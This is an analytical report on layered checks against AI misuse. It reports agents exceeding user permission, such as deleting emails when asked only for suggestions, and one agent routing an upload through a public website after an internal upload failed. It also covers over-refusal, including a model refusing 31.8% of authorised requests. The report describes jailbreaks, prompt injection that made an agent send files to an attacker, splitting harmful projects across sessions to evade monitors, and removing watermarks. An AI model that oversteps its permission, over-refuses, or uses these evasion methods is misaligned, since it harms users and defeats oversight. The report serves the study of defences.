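An agent passes a pair if it completes the authorised work and does nothing unauthorised in either version. On 100 pairs, the best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%. Astra explicitly refused or deferred 31.8% of authorised requests. Neon never carried out a prohibited payment, disclosure or similar action, but it read a protected record too early in 34.3% of unauthorised cases.

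Across all 11 configurations, 78.3% of violations in the unauthorised versions were premature reads, 12.4% were changes or disclosures without enough evidence, and 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the agent had enough evidence. These percentages depend on the choice of tasks. Zhao and Lin selected some after observing how models performed, and 42 of the 100 tasks restrict what an agent may read.

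Their separate set of 42 tasks, which they fixed before testing any model, is better evidence of the cause. On the 12 of these that restricted reading in the main experiment, four models passed between 30.6% and 86.1% of pairs. A short checklist that named the policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether they held, raised this to between 97.2% and 100%. The models could apply the rules but often did not anticipate which ones mattered.

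### Stating the rule before adding facts

The experiments by Yang and colleagues on approval gates also separate rules from facts. As well as testing the commercial products, they used one common procedure to have nine models, in ten settings, judge 143 unauthorised and 84 authorised actions. They varied what the models received and whether the request stated the limits of the user's permission:

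| Information the checker receives | Unauthorised actions missed, limits unstated | Missed, limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the agent's commands | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus results of earlier commands | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus each target's current owner, status and similar details | 59% | 1% |

More facts did not reduce misses when the request left out the rule. For example, the fact that a file belongs to a colleague is a reason to block its deletion only if a rule limits the user to deleting their own files. Once the request stated that rule, the same facts became useful.

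A checker that looks only for damage can also miss a breach of permission. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user who asks an agent to suggest emails she could delete. The agent deletes some itself. They turn out to be unimportant promotions, so she loses nothing valuable, but she had asked only for suggestions.

The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 real cases and ran them 6,864 times in total, with four models in three kinds of agent software. Agents exceeded their permission in 19.2% of runs. In matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the unauthorised action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, although the study didn't randomly assign which agents consulted the user.

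### More context can mislead a checker

Extra information can help a checker identify a target, but it can also contain an attacker's instructions or the agent's excuses. For this reason, auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations or command results. OpenAI's reviewer does receive the results.

Yang and colleagues found that, even with the limits stated, checkers missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations when they could not see command results and 4% when they could. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identification number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. The experiment did not test the risk of showing checkers these results, because nobody had planted hostile instructions in them.

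Anthropic uses a separate probe to scan untrusted material (files, web pages and command results) before the agent receives it. The probe adds a warning if the material looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. It doesn't approve actions; the classifier does that, without reading this material. The classifier could also be given selected facts from a trusted record, such as a job's owner, but no free text. This would recover some of the useful context while giving an attacker less opportunity to persuade the classifier than free text would.

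A monitor's accuracy depends on what it judges as well as what it receives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 conversation transcripts. It reports AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. On prompt injections, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52.

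The test made this gap likely because both the harmful and the harmless transcripts contained planted instructions. The agent obeyed them in the harmful transcripts and refused in the harmless ones, so only its response distinguished the two. The result supports checking the action, but it provides little evidence about a content monitor whose job is to find the planted text. Pramod and colleagues also cite earlier work in which monitors often did better with less information.

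### Judging one request or a whole account

Some harmful purposes become clear only over time. In one transcript that Pramod and colleagues built, an agent drafts an email to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would have no evidence to support it, and one at message 71 would be too late. When users split a harmful task into ordinary-looking steps, monitors that judged actions scored 0.95 on whether a transcript was harmful, but all the monitors were poor at timing the first alarm.

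A user can also spread the work over several conversations. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an improvised weapon. The average success rate was 18.7% when everything was requested at once, 26% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% in separate sessions. Splitting up the work didn't meaningfully help with some models, and the two projects can't represent all kinds of misuse.

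Their proposed detector, Magnet, keeps a record of what each account has obtained. Experts first list the components of various harmful projects. For each session *i*, the software makes a list *sᵢ* of ones and zeros showing which components the user received. It then combines the sessions:

*I* = *s*₁ OR *s*₂ OR … OR *sₘ*

A component has the value 1 in *I* if the user obtained it in any session. The software flags the account when *I* contains a large enough share of the components of one harmful project. Hundreds of innocent sessions don't remove anything from this record, whereas a short summary of the account's history might leave out the few details that matter.

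Magnet tracks what a user has received because a stated intention is easy to disguise. But a web developer who legitimately builds login pages and email software may, over several months, collect the same components as a fraudster. The record never shrinks, so the risk of a false alarm grows with ordinary use. Magnet also depends on the user keeping one account and on experts listing the project's components in advance.

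Reviewing an account adds evidence that no single request contains, but it may come after the user has most of what they need. Account review is therefore better suited to finding long-running misuse than to stopping one dangerous answer.

### Which harms show early and which show late

The request and the output are enough to recognise harm when almost nobody has a legitimate use for what the model produces, as with sexual images of children or detailed instructions for weapons of mass destruction. They can also be enough when an agent is about to break a rule its user has stated. In these cases, waiting for a later stage adds little information and gives the harm time to happen.

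Fraud usually becomes recognisable only after generation, because it depends on whether a claim is true. This is also the case for an intimate picture, which is abusive if the person shown didn't agree to its publication. A mail provider can recognise a large fraud campaign by its pattern, but otherwise the recipient or the person in the picture may have to identify the harm.

An agent that mistakenly acts on somebody else's file can get past both the permission gate and the server, because the gate has only the user's request and the server has only the ownership record. Preventing this requires giving the gate access to that record or writing the restriction into the server beforehand.

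Sometimes no stage has the information needed to tell harm from legitimate use. An employee who plans to sell a customer list may export it with the same command as a colleague who needs it for work, from an account with the same history and permissions. A check can't tell the two apart before the sale, but a limit on how many records anyone may export would reduce the damage.

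## Ways around each check, and what layers add

A check that has enough information to recognise harm can still fail if the harmful item never reaches it or reaches it in a different form. People can get around a check in four general ways: by moving to another model, platform or channel, by altering the item so that the check no longer recognises it, by getting the check switched off, or by using a route that the check allows.

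| Way around | Generation | Distribution | Point of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use another model, platform or channel | After X restricted Grok's account, the separate Grok app still made sexualised images of real people | Malicious calls through Microsoft Teams, which mail filters don't normally cover, rose nearly tenfold in a year | No documented case, but a buyer could order DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen |
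| Alter the item | Users have obtained forbidden answers by rewording requests | In tests, mail filters caught far fewer phishing emails after a language model had rephrased them | In tests, DNA screening software often missed altered versions of known toxins |
| Get the check switched off | A wrong setting left Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers off on its contractor platforms for eleven months | A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts off | No documented case, but Google's scam warnings for phone calls work only if the owner turns them on |
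| Use an allowed route | In tests, models gave more help with harmful projects when users split them across separate sessions | Hidden instructions made Anthropic's Cowork send files to an attacker's account on an approved server | Phishing victims enter an attacker's code on a genuine Microsoft login page |

Several of these examples come from tests or accidents rather than attacks, and switching channels doesn't require bad intentions. The Anthropic agent that tried a public website after an internal upload failed was only trying to finish its task. Switching is easy when there are many substitutes, but it was much harder for the spammers whose card payments depended on a few banks.

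Developers train their models to resist the reworded requests they know about, and attackers then find new wordings. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from outside participants. Many models now resist most of the older methods.

If a classifier misses altered items, its developer can retrain it. Routes that a check allows by design are harder to close, because closing them would also block legitimate users.

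### Users who switch checks off

Legitimate users often get around checks that slow them down. Claude Code users can write an allow-rule, which lets certain commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules such as allowing any Python program, which Anthropic considers practically the same because a program can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

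Users had turned the prompts off altogether at the start of 25% of interactive sessions. At some point, 62% of users had either worked without prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

OpenAI noticed similar behaviour among Codex users. Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users switch to a mode called Full Access, which lifts the sandbox's restrictions on the agent, or write rules that are too broad. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command that began with "python". These people worked at an AI company, so ignorance of the risks probably doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

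The figures don't show how much harm resulted, and some of the unprotected sessions may have run on disposable machines with little to damage. Both companies also published them while promoting automatic reviewers as a replacement for the prompts. Still, a gate's measured miss rate applies only where the gate is on. If a gate missed 10% of the harmful actions it checked, but a quarter of all harmful actions happened while it was off, the overall miss rate would be 32.5%.

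When the user switches out of auto mode, the allow-rules it suspended apply again. Employers can make auto mode the default for their staff, as Garner Health did for its 550 employees.

### Removing a watermark

Someone can also alter an item to remove evidence of where it came from, such as a watermark. Software watermarks text by using a secret key to favour some words slightly over others as the model writes. Which words it favours depends on the few words just before. A detector with the key can then check whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance.

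Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish between weak and strong watermarks. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, such as small edits. A strong one would survive any attack with realistic computing power, unless the attack made the output noticeably worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

1. The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still as good an answer to the original request.
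2. The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a series of such changes can lead to a wide range of other good answers.

The proof starts from the requirement that a detector rarely flag unmarked work, which means marked answers can be only a small share of all the good answers to a request. An attacker who keeps making small changes, and rejects those that lower the quality, will therefore almost certainly end up with a good answer that has no mark. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermark the developer used. The new answer can also differ in meaning from the old one. A student hiding the use of AI, for example, only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

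Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, partly because better models are better at judging quality. The second assumption fails if a request has only one good answer, but that answer couldn't carry a watermark either. The researchers also tested the attack on three text watermarks. Before the attack, the average detector scores were 3.5 to 8.2 standard deviations above the level expected in unmarked text. Afterwards they were 0.7 to 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.645. GPT-4 compared the texts and rated the originals only slightly better.

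Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, point out that the theorem doesn't make every watermark useless. It rules out a guarantee against determined attackers, whereas many people will never try to remove a mark. Ordinary editing weakens a mark too, however. Suppose an editor replaces each token with probability δ, and the signal at each position depends on that token and the *h* tokens before it. The share of the signal that survives is

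ρ = (1 − δ)^(*h* + 1)

Google's text watermark generally uses the four preceding tokens to help choose each new one. In a simplified model where a token keeps its signal only if it and those four are unchanged, replacing 10% of the tokens at random would leave 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the signal. The detector would then need nearly three times as much text for the same confidence, because the amount needed grows with the inverse square of the remaining signal.

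### Watermarks in use in 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. A voluntary Code of Practice calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't reliably carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone for text and requires one only for texts longer than 200 tokens. In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, texts of about that length could be too short for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing.

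OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company added Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May as a backup for the metadata. The metadata holds more information than the watermark but can disappear when someone resizes a picture or takes a screenshot. OpenAI extended the watermark to audio in July.

Evidence conflicts on how durable these marks are. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, SynthID survived screenshots and reposting in a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the robustness of Google's image watermark at over 99% for common edits, whereas *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites research in which basic alterations weakened its signal.

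*Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) tested three other watermarks, and all of them survived compression and blurring. But after edits with one AI image editor, detectors found the marks in only 16–24% of bedroom pictures and 34–42% of church pictures. They found them in 61–75% of a more varied set that included some smaller edits. With another editor, 95–100% of the marks survived. The edits were not meant to remove the watermarks, so a mark can be lost unintentionally.

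Detectors also make mistakes. Lead Stories (2026) found that Google's Gemini chatbot repeated its result for the first file in a conversation when asked about later files, a fault that Google fixed in July. Google released its SynthID detector worldwide on 7 October (Romero, 2026). Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had described five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector.

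A missing watermark proves little, because someone may have removed it or used a generator that never added one. OpenAI's verification tool therefore reports no firm conclusion when it finds no mark. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, suggest using watermarks mainly to estimate how much AI content is circulating, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to track a disease. A few removed marks would hardly affect such an estimate, but it would still leave out all content from models that don't add them.

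### What a second check adds

Since any one check can fail, Bengio and colleagues suggest combining several, for example a model trained to refuse, filters on its input and output, and a content monitor. This approach is known as defence in depth. Its value depends on how often a later check catches what an earlier one missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

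For two checks that each miss 10% of harmful items, the possibilities range widely:

| How the failures are related | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Harmful items that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% |
| Partly shared | 50% | 5% |
| Same blind spot | 100% | 10% |

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do the same calculation for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, using all ten is no safer than using one. They examined seven methods of aligning AI models and tentatively concluded that the methods share many failure conditions.

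This arithmetic assumes that either check can block an item by itself, which the second stage of auto mode can't do.

To measure how much errors overlap, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true. If two checks have the same miss rate *p* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that both miss is

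*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that they always coincide. With one method of reading the models' internal calculations, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Two checks that each miss 10% would together miss about 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

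Choosing a model from another family makes only a small difference. In the experiment, pairs from different families accepted the same false statement slightly less often than pairs from the same family with one method (8.9% compared with 9.8%) and slightly more often with another (8.9% compared with 8.4%). Judging facts differs from detecting misuse, so safety checks may be more or less correlated than these results suggest.

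Using better models has a drawback too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable.

A second check may be more effective if it uses different evidence from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe of the model's internal calculations agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining two text classifiers helped only modestly.

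A second check also adds little if it rarely catches anything. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused 13.6% of all commands, so they would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

All these figures are averages over a fixed set of cases. An attacker who can keep trying will look for items that pass both checks, so two checks that rarely fail together in ordinary use may fail together more often under attack.

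### Which stages are likely to fail independently

Checks at two stages are most likely to fail independently if they use different evidence and different organisations run them. For example, rewording a request may get a false invoice past a chatbot's filter, but it doesn't improve the sending account's record, which the mail provider checks separately. The filter and the mail provider's content classifier are more likely to fail together, because neither is likely to flag a polite note about new bank details.

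The accountant who receives the email has the same blind spot if she judges it by its wording, but not if she phones the supplier on a number she already had.

For agents, a permission classifier and a sandbox work well together, because someone who persuades the classifier to approve an upload still can't open a connection that the sandbox blocks. An agent and a reviewer built on similar models are more likely to make the same mistake, but withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, as Anthropic does, removes one cause of shared errors.

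Viewers see a label only if the developer adds a watermark and the platform reads it and displays the label, so these two steps aren't separate layers of protection. If each step fails independently 10% of the time, viewers get no label 19% of the time. Metadata and a watermark in the same file are separate layers when a platform can read either one. For example, a screenshot may remove the metadata but leave the watermark. If the generator adds neither, the platform has nothing to read.

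Layers can also interfere with one another. *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) reports on research suggesting that watermarking can change how a model behaves and make it less secure. Checks that would otherwise fail independently may also depend on the same setting. For example, a Codex user who switches to Full Access loses both the sandbox and the review of actions that would reach outside it.

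## What false positives cost at each stage, and who pays

Adding a layer of checks usually adds false alarms. If either of two independent checks can block an item, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless items, together they wrongly block almost 2%. Whether the added protection is worth it depends on how rare the harm is and how serious a false alarm is for the person affected.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

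Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* explains the problem for software that detects computer break-ins. Its first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and the test finds 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, so only about one positive result in 100 is correct. People tend to guess a far higher share because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

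The same calculation works for any check. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of harmful items that the check catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. Even software that caught both would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At one in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be correct. Missing some break-ins reduces this share much less. If the software caught only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms would still be correct at the lower false positive rate. Studies of power stations and factories led Axelsson to expect that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

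Now suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and that Claude Code's auto mode checks them all with the error rates Anthropic measured in March:

| | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone (8.5% false positives, 6.6% misses) | About 9 of 10 | 849 of 9,990 | About 1 in 90 |
| Both stages (0.4% false positives, 17% misses) | About 8 of 10 | 40 of 9,990 | About 1 in 6 |

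The base rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption. If 100 of the actions were dangerous, the two stages together would stop 83 of them and still block about 40 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the blocks would be correct.

With 10 dangerous actions, running the first stage alone would stop about one more of them but raise about 809 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed action does nearly 800 times as much damage as a false alarm. If each false alarm wastes a minute, a missed action would have to waste about 13 hours. Wiping a customer database might do that much damage, but deleting a branch of code that a programmer can restore in ten minutes would not.

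### What one false alarm costs

| False alarm | What the person loses | Do they find out? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied agent action | Usually a moment's delay | The agent gets the reason at once | The agent tries another way, or the user steps in |
| Refused prompt | A few minutes, or a long working session | Yes | They can reword it, apply for wider access or use another model |
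| Email filed as spam | Possibly an order or a job offer | Often not | Yes, if the recipient looks in time |
| Removed post | Its audience while it is down | Usually | They can appeal, but interest may have passed |
| Closed account | Mail, photos and access to other services | Yes, though the reason may be vague | Only if the company agrees |

A false positive rate that is tolerable for one check can be unacceptable for another. Auto mode's 0.4% rate does little harm because, according to Anthropic, the agent only has to retry once when an action is wrongly denied. A service that wrongly closed 0.4% of a billion accounts would lock out four million people.

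A lost email can do a lot of harm because it may go unnoticed. When Gmail rejects a message, the sender finds out and can phone instead. But when a message goes to the spam folder, it looks to the sender as if it was delivered, and the recipient has no reason to search for it.

An operator that is unsure about an item can limit the damage from a false positive by choosing a mild response. For example, Gmail can delay a message for closer inspection, and Deezer keeps AI-generated songs out of its recommendations without deleting them. Closing an account should require much stronger evidence.

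### Meta's change of policy

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, decided to accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms. It would keep searching for illegal and severe violations but rely more on users' reports for milder ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the decision to mistaken removals. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks.

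Meta switched off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the confidence threshold at which others removed a post, and in some cases added more rounds of review. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%.

Harmful content increased slightly. Meta measures this by prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. The second increase is small in absolute terms but is roughly a third, and Meta attributes part of it to its work on reducing mistakes. Other categories hardly changed. However, SMEX (2025), a Lebanese digital rights group, argues that the figures probably don't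 reflect what is happening on the platforms, because Meta had also changed what counts as a violation, including for hate speech.

Later figures cover the whole world. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, and that about one removal in ten was wrong. Both figures describe the same mistakes. The first is small because users posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, but 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct removals at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026.

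Meta calculates these percentages from samples that its own reviewers label, and it acknowledges that the reviewers sometimes mislabel posts. Averages can also hide sudden failures. In late 2025, a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

### Appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post or restricted an account, and to consider appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that the platforms reversed 30% of them.

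Maynard analysed large platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025 in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome. The rate was just under 10% at YouTube, 46% at TikTok and 94% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search had another 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes.

These percentages aren't error rates, because users appeal only some decisions, presumably the ones they think are wrong. A low rate could mean that a platform makes few mistakes or that it rarely admits them. Users who appeal too often also risk suspension. Platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", 1.52 million of them on YouTube.

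Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre overturned 52% of the nearly 600 removals it could examine and 63% of more than 2,100 decisions to leave a reported post up. With stricter thresholds, platforms would wrongly leave up fewer posts but wrongly remove more, so they would need better judgement to reduce both mistakes. The centre took 65 days on average to decide, and platforms don't have to comply with its decisions.

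Maynard found that 85.5% of decisions across all such bodies went against the platform, but that figure may overstate how often platforms were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default when a platform fails to send the disputed content. Users won 59% of the cases in which it examined the content, and 88% of all its cases once default decisions were included.

### An account closed over a family photograph

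The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes how losing an account can harm a wrongly flagged user. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco named Mark photographed a painful swelling in his young son's genital area because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied them to Google's servers, where a classifier for previously unknown child abuse images flagged them. Under Google's procedure, a human moderator would then have confirmed the result. Google disabled his account two days after he took the pictures.

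Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. He also lost his phone number, because he used Google's phone service, so he couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred. The investigator had been unable to reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but it refused to restore his account. He considered suing, but decided it was probably not worth $7,000.

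Google stood by its decision. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs and had found an earlier video in the account that they also considered problematic. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it was probably an innocent family moment. A father in Houston lost his account in much the same way, and the police cleared him too. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that neither man got his account back. A mother in Colorado waited four months for hers, and Google restored it only after the newspaper asked about the case.

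The photographs didn't show that a nurse had asked for them, so a moderator who saw only the pictures would lack that context too. An appeal can correct this kind of mistake by adding new evidence, but in this case even a police report wasn't enough. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those closures were mistakes, but an error rate of 1% would mean more than 2,700 accounts. Google now allows two appeals in these cases, and users can add information to the second.

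A classifier can also correctly flag a file whose owner has done nothing wrong. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. His report to a child safety organisation led to the dataset's removal, but he was locked out of his accounts for months.

Independent review has so far done little for people who lose an account. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and over 5,000 fell within its remit. It could examine fewer than 150 of these because platforms rarely supplied the content behind the suspension, and it overturned about a third of the suspensions it examined. It doesn't accept cases about child abuse material, so it could not have helped Mark.

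### Researchers blocked by misuse filters

A refused prompt usually does much less harm than a closed account, but the harm can be serious for people whose work resembles an attack. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that the security researcher Tim Becker could not resume several Claude sessions in which he was developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. If anything earlier in a conversation had triggered the filter, even a simple follow-up could fail, so researchers had to start again. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes similar frustration among developers and researchers. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often legitimate work is blocked.

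Some blocks of this kind are deliberate. Anthropic's explanation of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters sorts requests into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. The high-risk category includes exploit development and penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems. Anthropic acknowledges that both are part of security professionals' daily work, but intends to block them until it can better limit access to people it trusts. A researcher would call such a block a false positive, but a test based on Anthropic's rules would count it as correct. A published false positive rate can therefore leave out much of the disruption to legitimate users.

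Anthropic also blocks many requests that it would prefer to allow. It calls this a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a dangerous one is less likely to. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Blocking these requests may also harm people who never use Claude, if a researcher takes longer to find a flaw in software they depend on.

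Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt tasks such as malware analysis. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for less restrictive filters, but Anthropic says even approved users may have permitted work blocked.

Constantin reported in August that Fable 5's blocks in biology had been cut by 85%, which suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped work the company was willing to support. But a scientist's request isn't always safe. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that scientists were behind all five worrying biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September.

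### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

The party that runs a check often pays little for its mistakes:

| Check | Who mainly pays for a false alarm | Who mainly pays for a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's filter | The user, and the developer if the user leaves | Usually someone outside the conversation |
| Mail filter | The sender and the recipient | The recipient |
| Platform removal | The person who posted the item | The person it shows or attacks |
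| Agent's permission gate | The user | The user, or a colleague whose file the agent deletes |

Mail providers have relatively good incentives, because their own customers suffer from both kinds of mistake. A developer loses business when its model refuses too much, but victims of a scam written with that model may never learn which model the scammer used. The developer has more reason to be strict about rare disasters such as a biological attack, because it risks its reputation and possibly its right to release models.

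Scholars of law and economics often recommend that the party that could have prevented an accident most cheaply, known as the least cost avoider, bear its cost. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor refer to this principle when they suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A host can review an account's whole history much more cheaply than the victims of misuse can investigate the account.

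They also doubt that developers will look hard enough for some kinds of misuse. A developer that discovers its model is useful for hacking, and can't prevent that use, would have to admit to releasing the model anyway. So they want outside organisations to lead the tests for such misuse.

The party that can most easily prevent a harm doesn't always have a reason to act. X could easily have stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs, but the harm fell on the people in the pictures. Banks are better placed than the chatbot's developer to stop fraud by false invoice, because they can check the receiving account and hold the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to check who opens its accounts. But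 the rule covers only consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so a larger firm whose accountant paid a false invoice would still bear the loss.

Holding companies liable only for misses can encourage too many false alarms. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform risks a penalty if it leaves a reported intimate picture up, but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor quoted in the *Times* article, suspected a similar motive in Mark's case, because Google would find it easier to drop a few customers than to decide which family photographs are appropriate.

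### The power of a few gatekeepers

A chokepoint works because wrongdoers have few alternatives, but innocent people blocked there have few alternatives too. If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can try another, but someone who loses a Google account can't easily replace the email address that dozens of other services use to identify them.

Supporters of strong gatekeepers point to harm that nobody else would stop. In 2021 the American clearinghouse for child abuse reports alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, though that count included the two fathers' sons. One of its managers described Google's ability to find new images as "an example of the system working as it should". Gounder, a physician, stresses that Anthropic blocked the five biology projects voluntarily and that the law offers no equivalent protection. Such requests might go through if companies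 had to wait for legislation.

Critics object that private companies make court-like decisions without a court's safeguards. Google upheld its judgement of Mark even after the police had cleared him. The European Commission found that in the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms of service, not in response to reports of illegal content. This figure somewhat overstates the companies' discretion, since their terms also forbid much illegal content. Verification programmes reduce false alarms but give companies more power of this kind, because the developer decides who counts as a legitimate researcher.

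The EU leaves platforms free to set most of their own rules but requires them to give reasons and allow appeals. Companies whose appeal systems fall short risk fines of up to 6% of their global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, is examining for the first time how Meta disables accounts. Appeals keep the checks in place and give people a way to correct mistakes, but an outside reviewer can't judge a decision without the evidence. The head of Appeals Centre Europe told Courthouse News (*Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*) that platforms often blame "operational limitations" for not providing evidence when users challenge a suspension.

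## Which checks survive open-weight models

If a developer blocks someone from a hosted model, that person can download an open-weight one instead. The open-weight model's developer can't see what people do with their copies or take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't undo the release. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published the framework in November with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models.

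A check generally survives release if somebody other than the model's developer or user runs it:

| Stage | Check | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Filters on requests and answers | Gone for anyone who runs the model privately; a company that hosts it for others can add its own |
| Generation | Account review and suspension | Gone, because private users have no account with the developer |
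| Generation | Withdrawing or repairing the model | Gone, because old copies keep working |
| Generation | Refusal training | Removable |
| Generation | Filtering of the training data | Partly survives |
| Generation | Watermarks and metadata | Removable, or absent from the start |
| Distribution | An agent's permission gate and sandbox | Optional for whoever controls the computer |
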